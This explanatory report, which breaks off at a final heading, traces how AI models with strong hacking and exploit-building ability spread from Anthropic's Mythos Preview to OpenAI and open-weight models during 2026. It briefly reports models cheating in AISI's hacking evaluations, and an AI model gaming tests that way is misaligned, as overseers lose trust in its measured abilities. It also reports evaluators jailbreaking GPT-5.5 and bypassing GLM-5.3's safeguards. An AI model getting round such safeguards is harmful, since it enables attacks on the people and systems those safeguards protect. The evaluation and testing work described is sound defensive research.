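# Will powerful AI models keep arriving? The "first of many" view and its implications for systemic risk

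## What does it mean to call a powerful AI model "the first of many"?

On 7 April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public because of its skill at hacking. Mythos Preview is a large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text and computer code and answers requests in writing. Given the right tools, it can also run other software and work through a long task alone. Within about ten days, an investor, a central bank governor and a government testing body had each said that more such models would follow. If they were right, banks and governments have to prepare for an open-ended series of models from several developers, which is a much larger job than preparing for one model controlled by one company.

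### The announcement and Project Glasswing

Anthropic's launch statement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make software do what its owner never allowed. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. It let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it.

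Project Glasswing let selected organisations use the model for defence. Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation were among the eleven launch partners, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They were to find and fix flaws in their own systems. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

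One argument for limiting access to Mythos Preview was that it gave defenders a head start. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, reported that at the time of the announcement software maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found. A general release would have given attackers the means to find the unpatched ones. Anthropic also had no filters it trusted to block the model's most dangerous outputs, and planned to try new ones first on a less capable model. It intended the restriction to be temporary. Its stated goal was to let its users deploy "Mythos-class models at scale", so it was already describing Mythos Preview as one member of a category. In October 2026 Anthropic began moving Glasswing's members into a wider programme that gives vetted security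 professionals its newest models.

No major developer had withheld a model as too dangerous since OpenAI temporarily kept back GPT-2 in 2019, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model*.

### Who expected more models, and on what grounds

The announcement came just before the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank in Washington. Concern over Mythos dominated policymakers' discussions that week, although most had expected to focus on the conflict in the Middle East, according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026). The BBC's coverage of the week quoted James Wise, who called Mythos "the first of what will be many more powerful models" able to expose the weaknesses of computer systems, speaking on the radio programme *Today*. MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian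 news site, carried the BBC story, including his remark.

Wise is a partner at Balderton Capital, a venture capital firm, and chairs Sovereign AI, a £500 million state fund for British AI start-ups. The UK government announced the fund's first investment on 16 April in *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*. He kept the Balderton job when he took the public one, according to ITPro's *UK government targets 'sovereign AI' gains*. On *Today* he added that his fund was investing in companies that work on AI security, and that he hoped the models that expose vulnerabilities would also fix them. A forecast of many dangerous models also implies demand for the companies such a fund backs. He may still be right, but the views of people with less at stake are worth considering too.

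Tiff Macklem, governor of the Bank of Canada, made a similar point on 17 April. The Canadian Press, in Narcity's *World must grapple with AI risks*, paraphrased him as saying that Mythos was not a one-off event and that firms and regulators would have to work out how to manage such technology "on an ongoing basis". In June, Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, put it more bluntly to journalists in Brussels: "Mythos is just the beginning, there will be more like it," as quoted in The Next Web's *IMF chief warns advanced AI models like Mythos*.

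Neither official had tested anything, and Macklem said he didn't think anybody knew the full implications. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that evaluates leading models, had tested Mythos. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* judged it "likely that more models with these capabilities" would appear and added that future models would be "more capable still". The BBC story reported that AISI had found Mythos not dramatically better than an earlier Claude model, but AISI's own wording was stronger. It called Mythos "a step up" in a field where performance was already rising fast. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, so in April it could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target. Its prediction about future models is a judgement from the trend, and no test of a single model could establish it. But the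 trend was steep, as two years earlier the best models could barely complete beginners' hacking tasks.

The expectation came first from Anthropic. Carlini and colleagues wrote on launch day that "Mythos Preview is only the beginning" and that they saw no reason to expect a plateau, either in Anthropic's models or in other companies'. The statements of April and June are therefore not all independent findings. Some probably echo Anthropic, which had a product to promote. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that organisations rarely "suffer commercial detriment by predicting calamity".

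The sceptics in April gave the "first of many" view some of its best support. Peter Swire, who teaches cybersecurity at the Georgia Institute of Technology, told the magazine that a large fraction of professors in the field thought Mythos was "pretty much what was expected". If they were right, other developers were making similar progress and should produce comparable models in due course. Someone who thinks Mythos was a one-off leap that depended on something only Anthropic knew how to do has more reason to doubt that successors will come quickly.

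### What "systemic risk" means

The officials in Washington were worried about systemic risk as well as individual banks losing money to hackers. In finance, systemic risk is the risk that a failure at one firm spreads until the whole system stops moving payments and providing credit. A cyberattack can start such a chain. If a bank can't send payments, other banks are left short of cash they were counting on. Lenders who can't tell which banks are sound stop lending to any of them. Banks that need cash sell assets, which lowers prices for everyone who holds the same ones. An IMF analysis of May 2026 warned that losses from an extreme incident could "trigger funding strains, raise solvency concerns, and disrupt broader markets", as quoted in Dawn's *IMF warns of 'inevitable' AI cyber threats*. According to the same analysis, covered in Slashdot's *IMF Warns New AI Models Risk 'Systemic' Shock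 To Finance*, the risk is greater when many banks rent computers from the same few cloud companies, because one exploited weakness can hit all of them at once.

The EU's AI Act also uses the term "systemic risk", for a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose AI models that significantly affects the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society that can spread at scale. This definition includes risks that don't involve banks.

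### Finding a weakness and exploiting it

The meaning of "more like it" depends on which of the model's abilities we compare. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, distinguishes two abilities that an attacker needs. Vulnerability discovery means finding a flaw, for instance by reading code line by line. Exploit development means working out how to use a known flaw to crash a program or run one's own commands on someone else's machine.

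The cases that Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic described show the gap between finding a flaw and exploiting it. In FFmpeg, a library that most major video services rely on, Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw that every earlier human and automated check had missed, but the researchers thought it would be hard to turn into a working attack. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model found flaws that an outsider could trigger over a network. After several thousand scans, it had not managed to exploit any of them remotely, because Linux has several layers of defence, though it did write attacks that let someone with an ordinary account on a Linux machine take it over. In FreeBSD, another operating system, the model found a 17-year-old flaw in the file-sharing service and, with no human help after the first request, wrote an exploit that gives anyone on the internet complete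 control of the server.

The model stood out for its ability to exploit software flaws, which was also what worried its makers most. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, called this skill one of Anthropic's primary reasons for the limited release. It matters even for publicly known flaws, because a published patch shows attackers where the flaw was, and machines without the patch remain vulnerable. Until the patch is installed, those machines are protected by the time an attacker needs to build an exploit, which used to be days or weeks for a skilled person.

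Mythos Preview has a much stronger claim to be the first of many at building exploits than at finding flaws, where earlier models may already have been as capable. Epoch AI found a sharp rise in reported vulnerabilities after April but could not tell how much of it came from a better model and how much from the money that Glasswing had suddenly put into searching. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited piece of networking code, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the AI tools the project already had. AISLE, a start-up, claimed that even small models anyone can download recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. This is weaker evidence, because recognising a flaw that somebody else has already found is easier than finding it in a large body of code.

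### Frontier, closed and open-weight models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, so the label shifts to better models as they appear. Who can use a model is a separate question that depends on its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds.

With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights and customers send their requests to the developer's service, so the developer can watch for misuse, refuse requests or cut off a customer. Mythos Preview was closed, and only invited users had access. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights. Anyone with enough computing power can then run the model privately and retrain it, including to remove its refusals, and nobody can recall the copies. Project Glasswing was possible only because Mythos Preview was closed, since a developer cannot give defenders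 a head start with a model that attackers can download on the same day.

### Four claims in one phrase

Wise's phrase "many more powerful models" could mean a larger number of powerful models or many models of greater power. In its launch statement, Anthropic also claimed that the ability would spread to less careful actors and that this would happen soon. Any of these four claims could turn out false while others hold.

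**Rivals will match the model.** Carlini and colleagues reported that Anthropic had not trained Mythos Preview specifically to hack, and that its hacking skill came from general gains in coding, reasoning and working unaided. Any developer that builds an equally good programmer should therefore get a comparable hacker, whether or not it wants one. The claim would be weakened if other companies' new flagship models kept falling well short on the same hard tests with the same computing budget. Public results could understate rivals' progress, because a company may have a matching model it has not released, or overstate it, because two models that both score near the maximum on an easy test may still differ widely in ability.

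**Later models will surpass it.** This claim and the matching claim don't depend on each other. Anthropic's later models could surpass it even if no other developer matched it, or every developer could reach the same level and then stop improving. One disappointing release would be weak evidence against the claim. The evidence would be serious if several consecutive generations, from more than one company, showed no improvement on tests where higher scores were still possible.

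**The ability will spread to cheap or open-weight models.** Once it does, a developer can no longer limit who has the ability by controlling access to its own closed model. Anthropic expected such capabilities to "proliferate", potentially beyond those "committed to deploying them safely". The claim would be weakened if the best open-weight models stayed as far behind closed ones as before or fell further behind, if their makers stopped publishing them, or if running a capable one stayed too expensive for ordinary criminals. Any test of the claim has to cover exploiting flaws as well as finding them, because a small model that can only find them is no threat by itself.

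**All this will happen soon.** Wise, Macklem and Georgieva gave no dates in the remarks quoted above, and Anthropic wrote only that it would "not be long". A forecast without a date can't be proven wrong. However, Anthropic's launch statement said the work of defending the world's computer infrastructure "might take years", which suggests reading "soon" as before that work is finished. We can test the claim by measuring the capability lag, the time between one model reaching a level of ability and another model, or a whole class of models, reaching it. A lag of a few months would support the claim, while a lag of several years would count against it. The lag may also differ between types of model. For example, a rival's closed model might catch up within months while open-weight models took far longer.

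## Which leading models followed Mythos Preview, and how soon?

Anthropic expected other companies to need six to 18 months to release a model with similar powers, according to Logan Graham, who spoke to Axios (2026) at the launch and heads Anthropic's frontier red team, which tests its models for dangerous abilities. Others expected a shorter wait. The same Axios newsletter, citing a source familiar with the plans, reported that OpenAI was already finalising a similar model. Fortune (2026) wrote two days later that Anthropic was not the only lab producing such models. In Semafor's *Anthropic co-founder* (2026), Jack Clark, another senior figure at Anthropic, warned that the world had to prepare for AI hacking of this kind within the next few months. The Council on Foreign Relations cited reports that OpenAI was about six months behind.

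OpenAI took about three weeks to match Mythos Preview by a loose standard and about five months by a strict one. The estimate depends on which version of Mythos Preview we compare its models with and which tests we use.

### How AISI tests for hacking ability

Most of the public evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which uses two kinds of test. The simpler kind is the capture-the-flag task, a self-contained puzzle in which the model has to break into a target and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". AISI has 95 of these tasks at four levels of difficulty. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025. AISI reports that Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of attempts on them.

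Each of these tasks tests one skill, whereas a real intrusion can take dozens of steps across many machines. AISI builds simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, to test these longer attacks. Its range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The model starts without any password and must complete 32 steps to reach a protected database, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6.

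Mythos Preview failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which imitates an attack on an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary office computers between it and the industrial equipment, so the failure is weak evidence of how it would handle the equipment itself.

These scores may understate or overstate how well a model would do in a real attack. AISI stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes), while Mythos Preview was still making progress, so an attacker who paid for more tokens might do better. But the tests did not penalize the model for setting off alarms that would have alerted a real company.

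### GPT-5.5 catches up with one version of Mythos

AISI published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic's announcement. GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers*, which concluded that the head start promised to defenders was disappearing faster than expected. On the expert tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%, up from 52.4% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.4. Mythos Preview scored 68.6%, a little below AISI's first figure for it. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* noted that the difference between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview was within the margin of error. Like Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 failed on "Cooling Tower" and got stuck in the office computers.

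AISI concluded, as Anthropic had, that Mythos Preview's hacking skill was a by-product of general progress. A second company's model is much better evidence for that than Anthropic's claims about its own model.

GPT-5.5 was also easier to access than Mythos Preview. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, pointed out on the day of AISI's report that the model was already generally available. OpenAI put strict safeguards on the public version and reserved a more permissive version for vetted defenders. But AISI's researchers developed a universal jailbreak in only six hours, a way of prompting the model that got past its refusals on every malicious hacking request they tried. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

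Judging only by the April tests from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the capability lag between the two companies would be about three weeks. But in May AISI tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a version saved later in training). It completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10, the first time any model had finished the second range. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts.

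Six successes against three is weak evidence with only ten attempts per model, since two equally capable models would differ by at least that much about one time in four. But the result on "Cooling Tower" supports the same conclusion, as does Epoch AI's explanation for the change. AISI's first test had used an early checkpoint, while the participants in Project Glasswing had been using the stronger version since 7 April. GPT-5.5 had therefore matched a weaker model than the one Anthropic had supplied to those participants.

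The newer checkpoint had the same name as the old one, and Anthropic had not announced a new model, so measuring progress by counting launches will miss improvements like this.

### Did GPT-5.5 really match Mythos Preview?

Epoch AI tried to settle the question in June by combining about fifteen benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into a single index of hacking ability. Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model builds exploits. Epoch AI then fitted a straight line to scores since early 2025 and measured how far ahead of it each new model was. A model is "seven months ahead" if the trend line would have reached its score seven months later.

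By this measure, the April version of Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend line, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. If progress had stayed on the trend line, a model as good as Mythos Preview would have arrived around November 2026.

The intervals overlap, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but Epoch AI is confident that Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at building exploits. It argues convincingly that the two had looked equal because several benchmarks available in April were close to saturated, meaning that the best models were already near the highest possible score.

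Harder tests separated the two models. ExploitBench uses 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites, and measures how far a model gets towards full control of the program. ExploitGym uses 898 real flaws from several kinds of software. Mythos Preview's large lead comes mostly from these two tests, AISI's ranges and Anthropic's test of attacks on cryptocurrency contracts. Because the lead depends on four tests, including one created by the model's own developer, it could shrink when more results come in.

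GPT-5.5 appears to have matched Mythos Preview on separate hacking tasks and matched its early version on AISI's network. It does not appear to have matched the 7 April version at building exploits, the ability that led Anthropic to hold the model back. On the strict standard, Anthropic's rivals were therefore still behind in May.

### Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

The claim that later models would surpass Mythos Preview came true nine weeks after Anthropic announced that model, though the improvement was small. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, which it described as "only modestly above" Mythos Preview on tests of skills such as exploit development. On CyScenarioBench, the security company Irregular's benchmark of complete multi-step attacks, Mythos 5 finished 36.7% of its runs, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model.

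OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did not clearly pass Mythos Preview either. It scored 27% on CyScenarioBench, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI rated the model's hacking ability as "High", below the top level, "Critical", in its framework for judging dangerous abilities. Someone looking only at these two models in the summer of 2026 could reasonably have suspected that Mythos Preview was an isolated jump and that progress after it would be slow.

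### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level. A model reaches this level if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working exploits for them, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from a general instruction.

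Irregular's results come closest to a direct comparison with Anthropic's models. GPT-6 Astra scored 59% on CyScenarioBench, more than twice GPT-5.6 Sol's score and well above Mythos 5's 36.7%. In June, Epoch AI checked with Irregular that scores for different companies' models were comparable. Astra's score came later, so the comparison assumes that Irregular had not changed the test much in between.

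OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. The leading American models had averaged 76.2% on it in a British and American government test in July, according to The Decoder. But OpenAI worried about contamination, meaning that the test's answers might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a new version from 20 serious V8 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI started reporting to the software's maintainers.

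A company can use a rating of its own model as advertising, but OpenAI's framework also requires stronger safeguards for a "Critical" model, and OpenAI said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release to put them in place. Irregular agreed that attackers could do meaningful damage to real systems with Astra, but it saw no successful attack on fully hardened targets. OpenAI's experts, however, reported working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The two teams may have meant different things by "hardened", which has no fixed threshold.

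The 1 September announcement came just under five months after Mythos Preview was announced. By the strict standard, OpenAI caught up at about the short end of Graham's range, and by then it had a model that did considerably better than Mythos Preview. These dates are only a rough guide to when each company had the ability, because developers test models privately before announcing them. Anthropic, for example, was testing Mythos with a smaller group before April.

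### GPT-6.2 Astra and the "Zero Energy" test

AISI's April tests did not show whether any of these models could break into a well-protected network, so AISI built a harder range, "Zero Energy", with the security firm SpecterOps. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the work took five months and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI's earlier ranges contained a weak path planted for a model to find. Zero Energy follows many of the practices that security experts recommend, and AISI's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), describes it as having "no intentionally planted route to compromise".

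On 1 December the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had taken over the range's network in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had launched in mid-November, succeeded in all 12 attempts. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 and that an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

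Both Astra models succeeded in every attack on this network, so they differed only in speed and cost. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run was almost three times as fast, at 15.4 hours, and cost $168. Its quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI also saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments and build or repair their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before.

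The test conditions limit what we can conclude about real companies. AISI switched off the safeguards that block hacking requests, which is the right way to measure what a model can do but doesn't show what an ordinary customer could get it to do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reported that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. That makes the result less impressive, but if all three models had the same head start, GPT-5.6 Sol's failures suggest that it was not enough to win.

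The absence of a security team probably matters more. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra lasted 15 hours, so a security team would have had that long to notice the model and shut it out. It is still unknown whether the team would have succeeded.

In July the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that it had found models cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability, according to *Updates on AISI's work*. Some successes in such tests may therefore come from shortcuts around the task.

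| Date in 2026 | Model and developer | Main result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April (announced) | Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic | Early checkpoint: "The Last Ones" 3 of 10; failed "Cooling Tower" | AI Security Institute |
| 30 April (AISI results) | GPT-5.5, OpenAI | "The Last Ones" 2 of 10, or 3 of 10 in AISI's May figures; failed "Cooling Tower" | The Decoder; AI Security Institute |
| May (AISI results) | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | "The Last Ones" 6 of 10; "Cooling Tower" 3 of 10 | AI Security Institute |
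| 9 June (released) | Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic | CyScenarioBench 36.7%, against 29.2% for Mythos Preview | Epoch AI |
| By August | GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI | CyScenarioBench 27%; later failed every attempt at "Zero Energy" | Irregular; AI Security Institute |
| 1 September (rated "Critical") | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI | CyScenarioBench 59%; later solved "Zero Energy" in all 11 completed runs | Irregular; Constantin |
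| Mid-November (launched) | GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI | "Zero Energy" 12 of 12 | Constantin |

Every model in the table comes from Anthropic or OpenAI. The OpenAI models are good evidence that Anthropic had no secret that others could not work out, but they don't show that many developers will build such models. In the scores Epoch AI collected in June, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark both got 0% on CyScenarioBench. Gemini 3 Pro is older than Mythos Preview, so its score is weak evidence of what Google has built since. It is also unclear which of the two leading companies is ahead, because AISI had tested only one developer's models on Zero Energy when it published its December report.

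### Was Mythos Preview really the first?

Some critics doubted that Mythos Preview was the start of anything new. By 20 May, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) had reported that Anthropic's presentation of the model amplified both the perceived threat and the company's stature. The technical case for this view rests mainly on how well earlier or smaller models could already find flaws.

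AISLE found that small open-weight models could recognise flaws from Anthropic's showcase. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, pointed readers to an analysis of a smaller, cheaper model that did just as well when its user gave it more "scaffolding", meaning more guidance and structure for the task.

A user who supplies that guidance has already done part of the task. AISLE's result is more encouraging for defenders than damaging to Anthropic's claim, because many people can run cheap models on different parts of their code at the same time. It also doesn't show that small models are generally close to the frontier. In July, even the best open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading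 Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

The evidence from curl is harder to dismiss, but it only weakly suggests that Mythos Preview was no better than earlier tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw there and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI infers that the AI tools curl's developers were using had already found the flaws Mythos Preview would otherwise have discovered. The result is strong evidence that those tools were good. But if hardly any flaws were left, even a much better model would have found hardly any.

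Reports from companies in Project Glasswing are consistent with this. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite human researchers but said it had found no new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said AI had done a year's worth of penetration testing (attacking one's own systems to find weak points) in under three weeks, and credited frontier models in general, including OpenAI's. Anthropic itself reported that Claude Opus 4.6, which anyone could use, had found about 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source software.

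Models that were good at finding flaws probably began to appear before April 2026, and Mythos Preview was one of the stronger ones. Epoch AI thinks its practical advantage at this task was that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious. Its skill at building exploits probably helped with both, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. Maintainers who receive one with a report can start on the repair without first spending hours confirming that the flaw exists.

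## How soon do the same abilities reach models anyone can download?

In 2026, most estimates put open-weight models about four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. Defenders have that long before an ability reaches people whom no developer can monitor or cut off. The strongest open-weight models of the year came from Chinese developers, mainly Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), Moonshot AI and DeepSeek.

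### Measuring the lag

Evaluators measure a capability lag by running an open-weight model through the same tests as a series of older closed models, finding the earliest closed model it equals, and counting the time between the two release dates. In July the AI Security Institute (AISI) did this for GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June. On 70 separate hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. DeepSeek's V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, a model five months older.

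GLM-5.2 was further behind on "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It got only as far as Opus 4.5, which had come out almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore estimated the overall lag at four to seven months. The gap had narrowed, since AISI had found a lag of six to ten months in its internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025.

A long attack magnifies small differences in reliability, which may be why the lag was longer on the network. Suppose every step has the same chance of success and one failure ends the attack. A model that gets 98% of steps right would finish all 32 steps about 52% of the time, and one that gets 95% right would finish about 19%. Real models can retry a failed step, so this exaggerates the effect. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether it lacked the hacking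 skill for the next step or was unable to keep a long plan going. AISI trusts the network result less than the task result because it has fewer ranges than tasks.

The open models were much cheaper. A run of 100 million tokens on a range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for V4 Pro. At these prices, an attacker could solve more than 40 such tasks with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. The figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open models through other providers, so real costs may differ.

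In *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also put the model's hacking ability level with Opus 4.6. The model's overall ability was closer to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which makes the general lag six months. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI estimated a general lag of about eight months. Epoch AI reported in May that the lag had averaged four months since January on its index of general ability. Such estimates depend heavily on the choice of tests, so a difference of a month or two between them means little.

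### From Kimi K3 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

AISI warned in July that its estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Results from the next open model suggested that they might not do so quickly. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, which shows that it could sometimes take over a small, weakly defended network.

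K3 was further behind at building exploits. On ExploitBench, the test based on flaws in the Chrome browser's code engine, it scored 32.2%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, in which the attacker runs commands of their choice on the target. K3 achieved this in none of the 41 tasks, compared with an average of 20 for the leading American models.

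Moonshot released the successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compared it with Anthropic's June model on three new ranges that have stronger security than "The Last Ones". Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives the detailed results:

- "Doing Life" is a small company network with antivirus software on every machine, and the model starts inside it. K3.1 Pro completed the 23-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10.
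- "Doing Life Advanced" makes the model start outside, with no passwords and one vulnerable website to attack. K3.1 Pro succeeded once in 10 attempts. Mythos 5 never finished, though it reached step 21.
- "Zero Energy", the hardened network that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took over in every completed run, defeated both models in all 12 of their attempts.

With so few attempts, either model could be somewhat better than the other. Both failed Zero Energy, but this is weak evidence that they are equal, since two models of quite different ability can both fail a test that is too hard. Their average progress on the first range, 20 steps for K3.1 Pro and 19 for Mythos 5, is better evidence.

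K3.1 Pro became available through Moonshot's own service on 23 October, about four and a half months (136 days) after Mythos 5 came out on 9 June. Moonshot AI promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to release the weights by 4 November, and AISI confirms that they came out that month. Counting to 4 November makes the lag 148 days, or nearly five months. The later date matters more for security because copies of the weights can't be recalled after release.

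The true lag may be longer, because K3.1 Pro might also equal a closed model earlier than Mythos 5. Epoch AI noted that Mythos 5 was only a modest improvement on Mythos Preview. If Mythos Preview would have done as well on these ranges, the lag should be counted from 7 April. It would then be about six and a half months to K3.1 Pro's release and about seven months to the release of its weights.

Either way, AISI is right that the gap has "broadly held", which is bad for defenders because it means even the April jump in hacking ability reached downloadable models on the usual schedule. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 1 September. If the lag stays at four to seven months, an open-weight model of similar ability should appear between January and early April 2027. Faisal reports a less precise forecast from AISI, that open-weight models will probably match today's best closed models during 2027.

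### GLM-5.3 and exploit building

AISI's December tests did not cover exploit development, the skill that led Anthropic to hold Mythos Preview back. The best evidence on that skill comes from GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced on 14 August. According to Z.ai's own figures, in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, the model had caught up with Mythos 5 at finding flaws but not at exploiting them. It scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws, against 83.8% for Mythos 5. On ExploitBench it scored 54.4% against 78.0%, and on ExploitGym it completed 130 tasks against 247.

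Anthropic found a smaller difference. In its tests GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In Anthropic's paper *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells access to closed models, so it benefits from a finding that an open rival is dangerous, but the same finding makes its model look less exceptional. If the paper's conclusion is correct, an open-weight model reached roughly Mythos Preview's level within five months, sooner than the six to 18 months that Anthropic's Logan Graham had expected any other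 company to need.

The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on complete attacks in October. The model finished 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, and did not refuse any requests. GPT-6 Astra had finished 9 of 10 in a separate assessment, though the two sets of scenarios were not identical. Counting a scenario as finished after one success in several attempts is generous, since an attacker who needs to stay unnoticed may not get that many.

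CAISI estimated GLM-5.3's lag at about four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated it at six to seven months, using Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. That index relies mostly on tests of exploit building, where open models are weakest, which may explain the longer estimate.

| Open-weight model | Basis of comparison | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Separate hacking tasks | 4 months | AI Security Institute |
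| GLM-5.2 | "The Last Ones" | Almost 7 months | AI Security Institute |
| GLM-5.2 | General ability | 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Hacking ability | About 4 months | AsiaOne, citing CAISI's parent body |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's hacking index | 6–7 months | Barry |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Three new ranges, against Mythos 5 | 4.5 months to release, nearly 5 to weights | Dates from AISI and Moonshot AI |

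### Do test scores flatter open models?

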